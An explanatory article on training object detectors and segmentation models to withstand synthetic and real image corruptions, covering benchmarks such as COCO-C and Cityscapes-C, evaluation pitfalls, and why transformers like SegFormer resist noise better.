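# Training object detectors and segmentation models to withstand image corruptions

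## Image corruptions and what they do to detectors and segmentation models

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. Cars, robots and drones use both, and engineers mostly train them on sharp, well-lit photographs. Outdoor cameras produce worse images, because darkness causes sensor noise, bumps in the road blur the frame, and fog lowers contrast. Accuracy on such images often falls by half or more. Research on corruption robustness tries to reduce that loss, often by changing how models are trained. Many of the methods come from image classification, an easier task in which a network gives one label to a whole image, and their gains may not carry over to detection and segmentation.

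### How the models work

Detectors and segmentation models consist of a backbone and a smaller head. The backbone turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers in which each cell summarises a patch of the image, and the head computes the output from these maps. In a convolutional backbone such as the 50-layer ResNet-50, the first layers slide small filters across the image that respond to edges and spots. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns while the grid shrinks, until neighbouring cells correspond to points 32 pixels apart in the original image.

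Heads come in several designs. Faster R-CNN, the usual baseline detector, first proposes regions that might hold an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Mask R-CNN adds a branch that outlines the object inside the box, a task called instance segmentation. The YOLO family and RetinaNet skip the proposals and predict boxes straight from the cells of the feature maps. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, outputs a set of boxes directly, without a separate step to remove duplicates. Most of these heads use several feature maps of different resolutions. RT-DETR's head combines maps with cells spaced 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart, using the finer maps for small objects and the coarser ones for large objects.

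Kamann and Rother (2019) based their study, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, on the segmentation model DeepLabv3+. Its backbone uses filters with gaps between their weights, so that each filter covers a wider area without more computation. A pooling module then applies three more such filters, with gaps of different sizes, to gather context at several scales. A skip connection carries early, fine-grained features directly to the decoder, which outputs the class of each pixel.

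Few people train such a network from scratch, because labels are expensive. Cityscapes, a standard set of urban street scenes, has only 2,975 training images with detailed pixel labels. Developers therefore start with a backbone that has been pretrained, meaning already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They then attach a new head and fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on boxes or masks. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned networks with ImageNet backbones for twelve passes over COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with boxes and masks for 80 kinds of object.

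### How AP and mIoU score them

Both scores rest on intersection over union (IoU), the area that a predicted region A and a true region B share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A perfect match gives 1, and two regions that do not touch give 0.

Detectors are scored by average precision (AP). To compute it, an evaluation script sorts all predicted boxes of one class by confidence and works down the list. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box of that class reaches a threshold and no higher-ranked box has already been matched to that true box. At each step the script records precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the classes and usually given on a scale of 0 to 100.

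AP depends heavily on the IoU threshold. Pascal VOC, an older and simpler dataset, fixes it at 0.5. COCO averages AP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and Michaelis and colleagues score Cityscapes the same way. A detector that finds every object but draws loose boxes will score well on Pascal VOC and badly on COCO and Cityscapes.

For semantic segmentation, the script counts pixels. With TP the pixels that the model correctly gives to class k, FP those it wrongly gives to k, and FN the pixels of k that it misses,

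$$\mathrm{IoU}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

and the mean over all classes is the mIoU. Each class counts equally, so a rare class of thin objects, such as poles, weighs as much as the road.

### The fifteen corruptions

The standard test images are generated by software, because it is impractical to photograph the same street in clear air and in five densities of fog. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich wrote the corruption functions for ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of the ImageNet classification test. Michaelis and colleagues adapted these functions to images of any shape and applied them to the three detection datasets to make Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. Unlike adversarial attacks, common corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular model.

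| Group | Corruptions | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Random errors in pixel values; impulse noise drives scattered pixels to extremes |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Fine detail smears out |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Flakes, ice crystals or haze cover the scene, or the whole image brightens |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression | Tones flatten, shapes warp, or blocks replace detail |

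Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so a full test covers 75 corrupted copies of the test set. For COCO's 5,000 validation images, that is 375,000 images.

Severity levels are only a rough guide to how much a corruption changes an image. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how far each corruption moves COCO images from the originals. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as pixels change more. At severity 1, PSNR is 28.1 decibels for JPEG compression but 13.9 for fog. For elastic transform, severity 2 (12.8 decibels) changes the image far more than severity 5 (18.2). Elastic transform also warps the image without moving the ground-truth boxes, so part of the measured drop in performance comes from the mismatch between image and labels.

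Two formulas from Michaelis and colleagues condense the 75 results. Let $P_{c,s}$ be the detector's score (AP, or AP at threshold 0.5 for Pascal VOC) under corruption c at severity s, with $N_c = 15$ corruptions and $N_s = 5$ severities. Mean performance under corruption is

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_s}\sum_{c=1}^{N_c}\sum_{s=1}^{N_s} P_{c,s}$$

and relative performance under corruption is

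$$\mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

Corrupted accuracy is a model's accuracy on corrupted images, and retention is that accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on clean images. Retention alone can make a poor model look good. A detector whose accuracy falls from 20 to 15 retains 75%, and one whose accuracy falls from 40 to 20 retains only 50%, but the second is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

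### How much accuracy goes missing

The 2019 baseline is still the usual reference. All the models in this table have a ResNet-50 backbone and were trained on uncorrupted images. For the COCO rows, Michaelis and colleagues used already trained models from mmdetection, a public library of detectors.

| Model and output | Test set | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Retention (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, boxes | Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
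| Faster R-CNN, boxes | COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, boxes | Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Mask R-CNN, masks | COCO | 34.2 | 16.8 | 49.1% |
| Mask R-CNN, masks | Cityscapes | 32.7 | 10.0 | 30.5% |

Corruption lowers mask accuracy about as much as box accuracy. With the same backbone, the choice of detector also makes little difference to the proportion of accuracy lost. On COCO, RetinaNet drops from 35.6 to 17.8 AP and Cascade R-CNN, a multi-stage relative of Faster R-CNN, from 40.4 to 20.1, so both lose about half. The drop in the Pascal VOC row looks smallest partly because the 0.5 overlap threshold accepts loosely placed boxes, so only the COCO and Cityscapes results are directly comparable.

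Over seven years, detectors have improved on both clean and corrupted images, but the gap between the two has not closed. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that an unmodified YOLOv8s scores 46.1 on COCO and 25.5 on COCO-C, retaining 55% of its clean score, while Faster R-CNN scores 37.6 and 17.5. The newer detector scores 8 points higher on corrupted images, but still far below the older one's score on clean images.

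The loss also grows steadily with severity, and even mild corruption lowers accuracy. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR on COCO, giving each image one fixed corruption type and raising its severity. AP fell at each step for all four models, and the transformer-based RT-DETR declined in much the same way as the YOLO models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors from many years of research, found that clean scores have risen faster over time than scores on each model's single worst corruption.

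Real bad weather also makes detectors less accurate. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime driving images and tested them, without any adaptation, on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 dropped by up to 62.9% at night. Some of that drop comes from differences in cameras and roads, because the training and test images are from different datasets. Software corruptions avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use them even though they look artificial.

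### Small objects

Faster R-CNN retains half its AP on COCO and a third on Cityscapes, measured with the same score on the same 15 corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that the many small objects in Cityscapes explain the difference, but they ran no experiment that isolates object size. Cityscapes also has far fewer training images, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

Corruptions can hurt detection of small objects more than large ones, partly because the same shift in a predicted box lowers a small object's IoU more. Suppose that blur or noise shifts an otherwise perfect box sideways by two pixels. For an object 100 pixels square, the IoU is still 0.96, and the box passes every COCO threshold. For an object 10 pixels square, the IoU is 0.67, and the box fails the six thresholds from 0.7 upward.

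The other mechanism is in the backbone. An object 16 pixels wide spans two cells in the grid with 8-pixel steps but only half a cell in the grid with 32-pixel steps, so the head depends on early, fine-grained features to find it. Low-level damage reaches those features first, and Becker and colleagues note in their work on degradation manifolds that only severe damage spreads into the later layers. A large object also leaves traces in the coarse grids that can survive mild noise, but a small object leaves little there.

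### Why a few bad pixels can hurt more than fog

How much a corruption changes an image's pixels is a poor guide to how much accuracy a detector loses. Michaelis and colleagues compared the two on Pascal-C, using root mean square error (the typical difference between damaged and original pixel values) and the retention of Faster R-CNN. The correlation was weak, and retention tended to be higher for corruptions that changed the pixels more (r = 0.45). Retention also tended to be higher when structural similarity, a measure that compares local patterns instead of single pixels, was higher, but this correlation was about as weak (r = 0.48). Both correlations are uncertain because they come from only 15 corruptions.

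Fog blends every pixel toward a pale grey, so nearly all values change, but the outline of a car stays in the same place. Impulse noise leaves most pixels unchanged and pushes scattered ones to extreme values, each of which creates a sharp edge that isn't in the scene. The first filters of a backbone respond to sharp edges, so these false edges affect every later layer.

Kamann and Rother's results show that corruptions damage segmentation models very unevenly. DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone scores 76.6 mIoU on clean Cityscapes images, 55.9 under fog (averaged over five severities), and 7.2 under impulse noise (averaged over only the three mildest). Yet over those three severities, fog changes the pixels much more than impulse noise does, according to the PSNR values Becker and colleagues give for COCO images. Impulse noise changes the pixels more only at severity 5, where it affects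 far more than a few of them.

The other results mostly fit, with some exceptions. *Weather* is a poor category, because the same segmentation model keeps only 12.0 mIoU under snow and 22.8 under frost, which both lay new shapes over the scene, while fog harms it only about as much as defocus blur (56.6) and motion blur (58.5). Blur destroys local detail, so false detail seems to harm this model more than missing detail does. Detectors are more sensitive to blur. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) finds that YOLO models trained on COCO cope well with changes of lighting but poorly with noise and strong blur. Models trained on a small set of tool images handled blur better, apparently because the tools' shape and colour survived it. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that, at high severity, pixelation and all three kinds of noise each bring the AP of YOLO-World, a detector that finds objects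 from a text description, close to zero.

Heavily distorting training images may do little to prepare a model for sensor noise if the distortion leaves edges intact.

### Remedies from image classification

Classification researchers met the same problem earlier and built several training methods against it. A class label stays true when a method repaints or warps the picture, while a box or a mask can stop fitting the object, so none of the gains carries over automatically. Five methods recur in work on detectors and segmentation models:

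- Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet repainted with the textures of paintings, meant to reduce texture bias, the tendency of a network to rely on surface patterns more than on shape.
- AugMix blends an image with several randomly edited versions of itself and adds a consistency loss, a penalty for giving different predictions on two versions of one image.
- DeepAugment passes each training image through an image-to-image network after randomly altering that network's internals, which yields oddly distorted but recognisable copies.
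- Adversarial noise training (ANT) trains a noise generator alongside the classifier: the generator learns the noise that causes the most errors, and the classifier learns to withstand it.
- PRIME mixes random changes of colour, shape and spatial frequency, drawn from mathematical families chosen for their variety.

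## Setting up a fair test before changing the training

To test whether one of these methods helps a detector, a developer trains it twice, once with the method and once without, and compares the scores. This comparison can go wrong in several ways, and the errors can be as large as the gains.

### Baseline, held-out corruptions and repeat runs

The two models should differ only in the method under test, because the backbone, starting weights, image size and training length all change AP. Training length is easy to get wrong when a method adds images. Michaelis and colleagues, for example, built one training set by adding a stylized copy of every image to the originals. With the same number of passes over the data, a model trained on this set processes twice as many images, and part of its gain may come from the extra training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations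 and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, halved the number of passes when they trained a classifier on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together.

The 15 test corruptions must stay out of training, a rule Michaelis and colleagues set for their benchmark because the score should measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen in training. Even a small share of training images with a test corruption can inflate the score, because networks learn a corruption quickly once they have seen it. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As they lowered the share of impulse-noise images, the test error stayed low until that share was almost zero.

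Most methods have settings to tune, such as how strongly to distort each image, and tuning requires some corrupted images. The benchmark provides four extra corruptions for this purpose: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (splashes on the lens) and saturate (stronger or weaker colours). Mintun and colleagues point out that these look much like the 15 test corruptions. Becker and colleagues group corruptions by cause and visual effect, and all of the extra corruptions except saturate share a group with test corruptions. Speckle noise at severity 3 is also about as strong as Gaussian noise at the same severity (a PSNR of 16.5 against 15.8 decibels on COCO). Tuning heavily on speckle noise is therefore nearly the same as tuning on the test noise, though it is still much better than tuning on the test set itself.

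Finally, the same training recipe gives a slightly different model each time, because the order of the images and some of the starting weights are random. Mintun and colleagues trained most of their ImageNet classifiers five times, and the standard deviation of their error on ImageNet-C ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The error was 49.2 ± 0.7% for AugMix and 49.3 ± 0.2% for Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image. These results don't show which is better.

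Detection results often come without such ranges. Michaelis and colleagues give one figure per model, as do Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) in *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection*, which introduces an augmentation that treats objects and background separately. In the 2023 paper, a simple method called Cutout raises mPC on Cityscapes-C from 15.4 to 15.7, which could easily be chance. Training every detector five times takes a lot of compute, but training only the baseline three times gives a rough idea of how large a difference chance can produce.

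### Retention can rise while the model gets worse

Michaelis and colleagues replaced every COCO training image with a stylized copy and trained Faster R-CNN on the copies. The detector had lower AP than the baseline on both clean images (21.5 versus 36.3) and corrupted images (14.1 versus 18.2). Retention still rose from 50.2% to 65.6%, because clean AP fell by a larger proportion.

Corrupted accuracy alone can also mislead because it rises whenever a detector improves in general. Michaelis and colleagues compared Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and with the much larger ResNeXt-101. The larger backbone scored 5.2 points higher on corrupted COCO images and 5.0 points higher on clean ones, so the gap between clean and corrupted AP stayed at about 18 points. Retention (rPC) still rose to 56.6%, so a rise in both mPC and rPC does not show that a model loses fewer points to corruption.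 Michaelis and colleagues rank models by mPC but ask for clean AP, mPC and rPC together, and a reader needs all three.

The scores for individual corruptions are also worth reporting, because two detectors with the same mPC can fail under quite different conditions. The baseline of Lee and colleagues has an mPC of 15.4 on Cityscapes-C, but it scores 0.5 under Gaussian noise and 40.1 under elastic transform, which is almost the same as its score on clean images.

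### Scores from different papers

Copying a baseline from an earlier paper saves time but rarely gives a fair comparison. On Cityscapes, the Faster R-CNN baseline of Michaelis and colleagues scores 36.4 AP on clean images and 12.2 on corrupted ones. Lee and colleagues measured 42.2 and 15.4 with nominally the same model and test, probably because of some difference in training, such as the schedule or the starting weights. The 3.2-point gap on corrupted images is larger than the whole gain Lee and colleagues found for AugMix, which raised their score on those images from 15.4 to 18.1.

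Mixing baselines can change how good a method looks. Lee and colleagues list a detector trained with stylized images at 36.3 AP on clean images and 17.2 on corrupted ones, next to their own baseline of 42.2 and 15.4. In that comparison, stylization lowers clean AP by 5.9 points and raises corrupted AP by 1.8. But both stylization figures are identical to those Michaelis and colleagues report for training on original and stylized images together, so they may come from that older paper and not from a new run. Against the older paper's baseline, the same method loses 0.1 points on clean images and gains 5.0 on corrupted ones. If the figures were reused, the comparison by Lee and colleagues greatly understates how well stylization works.

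Papers also use mPC to mean different things. On Cityscapes-C, Lee and colleagues compute it in the standard way. On a second driving dataset, they use mPC for an average over four conditions (clear night, rainy dusk, rainy night and daytime fog), with no severity levels. Michaelis and colleagues themselves label some columns "mPC" that hold the AP for a single condition, such as rain. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports the score on the worst corruption at severity 3, which will usually be far below any average. Some researchers save time by giving each test image one corruption at one severity instead of all 75 combinations.

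Corruption functions with the same name can produce different images. Becker and colleagues compared two Gaussian blur functions, each with five severities. At severity 1, the ImageNet-C version visibly blurs the image (a PSNR of 27.5 decibels), while the version from an image-quality toolkit leaves it unchanged. Loading corrupted images from compressed files can also change the results, especially for fine-grained damage, so Mintun and colleagues applied their corruptions in memory.

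The safest course is to retrain the baseline and any competing method in one codebase, and to use older papers only for the size of their gains over their own baselines.

### When the training images resemble the test

Keeping the 15 corruption functions out of training does not guarantee a fair test, because a different function can produce a similar picture. Mintun and colleagues began by demonstrating this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They trained classifiers on images that each blended several randomly edited copies of one picture. None of the edits was a blur, but classifiers trained with geometric edits such as shifts and rotations still did much better on motion blur than the baseline. Those trained with colour edits did not. The geometric edits helped because several shifted copies of a picture look blurred when laid over each other.

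To measure this kind of overlap, they used the last hidden layer of a classifier trained with only standard augmentation. This layer holds the list of numbers from which the network computes the class. For any image edit $t$, whether augmentation or corruption, they ran 100 images $x$ through the network with and without the edit and averaged the change in these features $\hat f$:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

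Two edits that change the features in the same way end up close together, even if their code has nothing in common. An augmentation method $p_a$ produces many random edits, so they drew a sample $A$ of 100,000 of them. The *minimal sample distance* between the method and a corruption $p_c$ is the distance from the corruption's average position to the nearest of these edits:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

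They chose the nearest edit instead of the average edit because of the impulse-noise experiment above. A network can learn a corruption from a few similar training images, so a method with widely varied edits can help against many corruptions even though its average edit isn't close to any of them.

They then built 512 augmentation methods from every subset of nine basic edits, trained a classifier with each, and compared each method's distance to each corruption with the classifier's error on that corruption. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions (1 would mean that distance and error rank the methods identically). Published methods followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and also to frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels and so acts more like noise than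 blur.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles and a checkerboard pattern that covers parts of the image. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this selection before seeing how the augmentation methods performed on it. The table gives classification error, so lower is better, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

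| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (baseline) | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

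AutoAugment is a set of edits selected by an automatic search to improve clean accuracy. The gains for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows are less certain because the researchers used weights that other groups had released, with different training settings.

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. As a control, Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong classifiers that do not rely mainly on augmentation. These showed no consistent drop, so the new set is not simply harder. Stylized-ImageNet's result is harder to explain, because its images don't look like any of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The researchers suggest that it may help mainly against fine-grained damage, which is rarer in the new set, but they did not test this.

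These experiments all use classifiers, but detection results show a similar pattern. Photometric distortion, a common augmentation for detectors, randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast and colour. In the results of Lee and colleagues, it raised mPC on Cityscapes-C from 15.4 to 16.9. Almost 90% of that gain came from brightness, fog, frost and contrast, because the detector had trained on similar changes of tone. AP under frosted-glass blur fell from 16.5 to 14.1, and AP under all three kinds of noise stayed below 3.

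Training on edits that resemble the test corruptions is legitimate and may be what a car driving at dawn needs, but a better score on that test doesn't show general robustness. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding dissimilar edits to an augmentation method usually does little harm, so a wide mixture is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know what damage to expect. They recommend also testing on a second group of corruptions that look unlike the first and are kept out of training. Detection researchers could use most of their ten new corruptions, except any that warp the image, as elastic transform does.

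### Do synthetic corruptions predict real bad weather?

No corruption function exactly copies the real snow and darkness a car meets. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether segmentation models that do well on synthetic corruptions also do well in real bad conditions. They scored models trained on Cityscapes, ranging from the 2015 network UNet to recent transformer-based ones, on two sets of images. The first was Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions, all at severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The second was ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two scores across the models, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none.

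| Synthetic score | Real score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Scores on synthetic snow correlate well with scores on real snow, although the two look quite different to a person. Scores on synthetic fog correlate poorly with scores on real fog, and synthetic frost is a better predictor. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the fog function does not capture how real fog distorts a scene. The brightness result is unsurprising because that function lightens images, while night darkens them. None of the 15 corruptions represents rain. A model's score on its worst corruption correlated slightly better with its ACDC score than its mean score across the corruptions did.

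Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers can use synthetic corruptions in place of images collected in bad weather. This is reasonable for ranking existing models, at least for segmentation and on average, but a training method that raises the synthetic score may not raise the real one. The models in the study differ in architecture and backbone, and a better backbone may well raise clean, synthetic and real scores together, which alone could produce a high correlation. A training method may have a much narrower effect. For example, adding noise to the training images should raise the scores for the three noise corruptions, and therefore the mean, but there is little reason to expect better results in real fog.

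The study cannot rule this out because it groups models by architecture and backbone and does not compare training methods on a fixed network. Some of its data points also come from closely related models, such as six sizes of SegFormer, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Michaelis and colleagues ran a more direct check on detectors, using BDD100K, a large collection of real driving scenes. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images and tested it on rainy and snowy ones, then trained it on daytime images and tested it on nighttime ones. Training only on stylized images, which had raised the synthetic-corruption score (mPC) on Cityscapes from 12.2 to 14.7, lowered AP on BDD100K from 27.6 to 21.0 in rain, from 23.6 to 18.7 in snow and from 21.5 to 16.8 at night. The comparison isn't perfect, because the gain and the losses come from different datasets.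 The same method lowered mPC on COCO, and it might have done so on BDD100K too.

Training on original and stylized images together added 5.0 points of mPC on Cityscapes, but only 0.4 points in real rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night on BDD100K. The smallest of these gains could be noise, since there were no repeat runs. The BDD100K weather is also fairly mild, and many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads, so there was little lost accuracy to recover.

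A better study would train one architecture with many different methods and test whether the change in mPC predicts the change in performance on real bad-weather images. Until then, a developer can use synthetic corruptions to discard weak methods quickly, then test the rest on real images. The real test sets for each condition should be the same size, because AP tends to fall as a test set grows. Michaelis and colleagues therefore used 725 images each for clear, rainy and snowy weather.

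## Choosing the architecture: SegFormer, Swin and convolutional networks

The choice of network has a large effect on accuracy on corrupted images. Among segmentation models whose backbones have about 25 million parameters, one with a ResNet-50 backbone scores 76.6 mIoU on clean Cityscapes images and 36.8 on corrupted ones, while a transformer scores 81.5 and 66.4. A convolution works on a small neighbourhood of cells in the feature map, whereas a transformer layer uses self-attention, which computes each cell as a weighted average over many cells, including distant ones.

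### How SegFormer works

SegFormer (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a segmentation transformer with a four-stage backbone and a very small head. It comes in six sizes, from B0, with 3.4 million backbone parameters, to B5, with 81.4 million.

The first step turns the image into tokens, each a list of numbers describing one small patch. ViT, the first widely used transformer for images, cuts the image into separate squares of 16×16 pixels. SegFormer instead moves a 7×7 window four pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap, which keeps the features continuous across patch borders.

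Before each stage after the first, a 3×3 window moves across the grid two cells at a time and merges neighbouring tokens. The four stages produce grids with cells 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart, much as a convolutional backbone does. ViT produces only one coarse grid, which is a poor fit for small objects.

Inside each stage, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the second token's value flows into the first:

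$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the softmax turns each token's match scores into weights that add up to 1. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. A 1024×1024-pixel crop has 65,536 tokens in the first stage, so full attention would need 4.3 billion weights. SegFormer first merges the keys and values in groups of 64, which leaves 1,024 of each and cuts the number of weights to 67 million. The groups shrink to 16, 4 and 1 in the later stages, so every stage compares its tokens with 1,024 keys that together cover the whole crop.

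Attention ignores the order of the tokens, so a transformer needs another source of information about position. ViT adds a learned vector for each cell of a fixed grid and has to interpolate these vectors when the image size changes. SegFormer replaces these vectors with a 3×3 convolution in the feed-forward layer, the small network that processes each token after attention. The convolution pads the image border with zeros, which gives the network enough information about position. When Xie and colleagues switched from 768-pixel windows to whole images on clean Cityscapes, mIoU fell from 77.3 to 74.0 with position vectors, but only from 80.5 to 79.8 with the convolution.

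The decoder consists only of linear layers (MLPs). It converts the four feature maps to the same number of channels, upsamples them to the finest resolution, concatenates and mixes them, and predicts a class for each cell. It has only 3.3 million of SegFormer-B5's 84.7 million parameters. Xie and colleagues argue that this simple decoder is enough because the last stage of the backbone already draws on a wide area of the image. On clean images from ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, the decoder reached 45.4 mIoU with the B2 backbone but only 34.7 with a ResNet-50 of about the same size.

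All of these component tests used clean images. Xie and colleagues tested only complete models on corrupted images, so their results don't show which part makes SegFormer robust. Their claim that the convolution gives "more robust encoders" concerns changes in image size, not noise or snow.

### SegFormer-B5 against DeepLabv3+

Xie and colleagues trained SegFormer-B5 on clean Cityscapes images and tested it on 16 corruptions. This set leaves out zoom blur, elastic transform and pixelation from the usual 15, and adds speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate. The table gives mIoU, with group averages calculated from the individual corruption scores. Xception-71 is the DeepLabv3+ backbone with the highest clean score.

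| Images | DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | SegFormer-B5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.6 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| Blur | 55.0 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| Noise | 13.7 | 21.6 | 61.6 |
| Digital | 45.4 | 53.5 | 74.4 |
| Weather | 33.2 | 38.4 | 59.4 |
| All 16 corruptions | 36.8 | 43.2 | 65.8 |
| Retention | 48.0% | 55.0% | 79.9% |

SegFormer-B5 leads in every group, with by far the widest margin under noise. It scores lowest on snow, at 40.7 mIoU. Xie and colleagues report a gain of up to 588% on Gaussian noise, but the figure is that large mainly because the weaker models score below 10.

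Xie and colleagues copied DeepLabv3+'s scores from Kamann and Rother instead of retraining it. Both groups average noise over the three mildest severity levels and all other corruptions over all five, but their training differs. Kamann and Rother used crops of 513×513 pixels, while Xie and colleagues used 1024×1024. Kamann and Rother also could not reproduce DeepLabv3+'s published clean scores, and they suspect the cause was their hardware, which could not handle the recommended crop size. SegFormer's backbone was pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, while Kamann and Rother do not name their pretraining data in their main text.

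The copied baseline is therefore probably a little weak. In a separate comparison on clean images, Xie and colleagues list DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone at 80.9 mIoU, against 77.1 in the copied scores, although testing at several image scales may explain part of the difference. A few points of clean accuracy are unlikely to explain the 48-point gap under noise.

Another research group measured scores similar to those in the SegFormer paper. *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (Rodriguez Salgado, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on perturbing SegFormer's features during training, reports 66.7 for the ordinary SegFormer-B5 on the same 16 corruptions. The scores for impulse and shot noise are 63.4 and 52.3 in the SegFormer paper but 55.2 and 65.4 in the 2024 paper, so one of the two may have swapped the columns. The average for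 the noise group barely changes either way.

### Why attention might filter noise

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) give the most developed explanation in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*. They fed random noise into two transformers and a ResNet-50 and measured how much of it remained after each block. In the transformers, the noise shrank steadily through the attention blocks. In ResNet-50, it shrank mostly where the network downsamples and levelled off in the ordinary convolution blocks, so more of it remained at the end. Over the same transformer layers, tokens from the same object became more alike and formed clusters. Attention averages similar tokens, so random errors in them partly cancel.

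Zhou and colleagues also showed that, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, a self-attention layer performs one step of a compression procedure that discards noise and keeps the underlying signal. This result is consistent with SegFormer's large advantage under noise but has little bearing on snow or blur. The noise experiment also shows only a correlation between attention and robustness, because the networks differ in more than attention.

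If averaging over the whole image is what helps, limiting attention to a small area should hurt. Swin, a popular transformer for detection, computes attention only within small windows, which it shifts between layers to spread information. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Swin-T, its smallest common version, scores 47.3 mIoU on corrupted Cityscapes images. DeiT-S, a ViT with attention over the whole image, scores 55.4, even though its clean score is two points lower than Swin-T's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that irrelevant tokens gain weight in Swin because attention must be distributed within each window, even when the window contains nothing important.

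### Fully attentional networks and steadier attention

Zhou and colleagues used this explanation to design fully attentional networks (FANs). In an ordinary transformer block, the feed-forward layer mixes the channels (the separate numbers in each token) in the same way for every image. A FAN block also weights the channels according to the image. It averages the channels into one summary value per token, compares each channel with this summary across the whole image, and converts the result into a weight between 0 and 1. Channels that do not fit the pattern of the scene get less weight. Putting FAN blocks into Swin-T raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.4% to 59.4%. For segmentation and detection, Zhou and colleagues used a hybrid with convolutions in the first two stages and FAN blocks in the last two.

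Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, found a weakness that even FAN shares. Nearly all output tokens in a layer give most of their weight to the same few input tokens, and when Gaussian noise is added to the image, a different few take their place. They proposed two remedies:

- Token-aware average pooling (TAP) mixes each token with its neighbours before attention. A small predictor weighs four options for how far apart those neighbours lie, including no mixing at all.
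- The attention diversification loss (ADL) is an extra training penalty that discourages output tokens from all relying on the same inputs.

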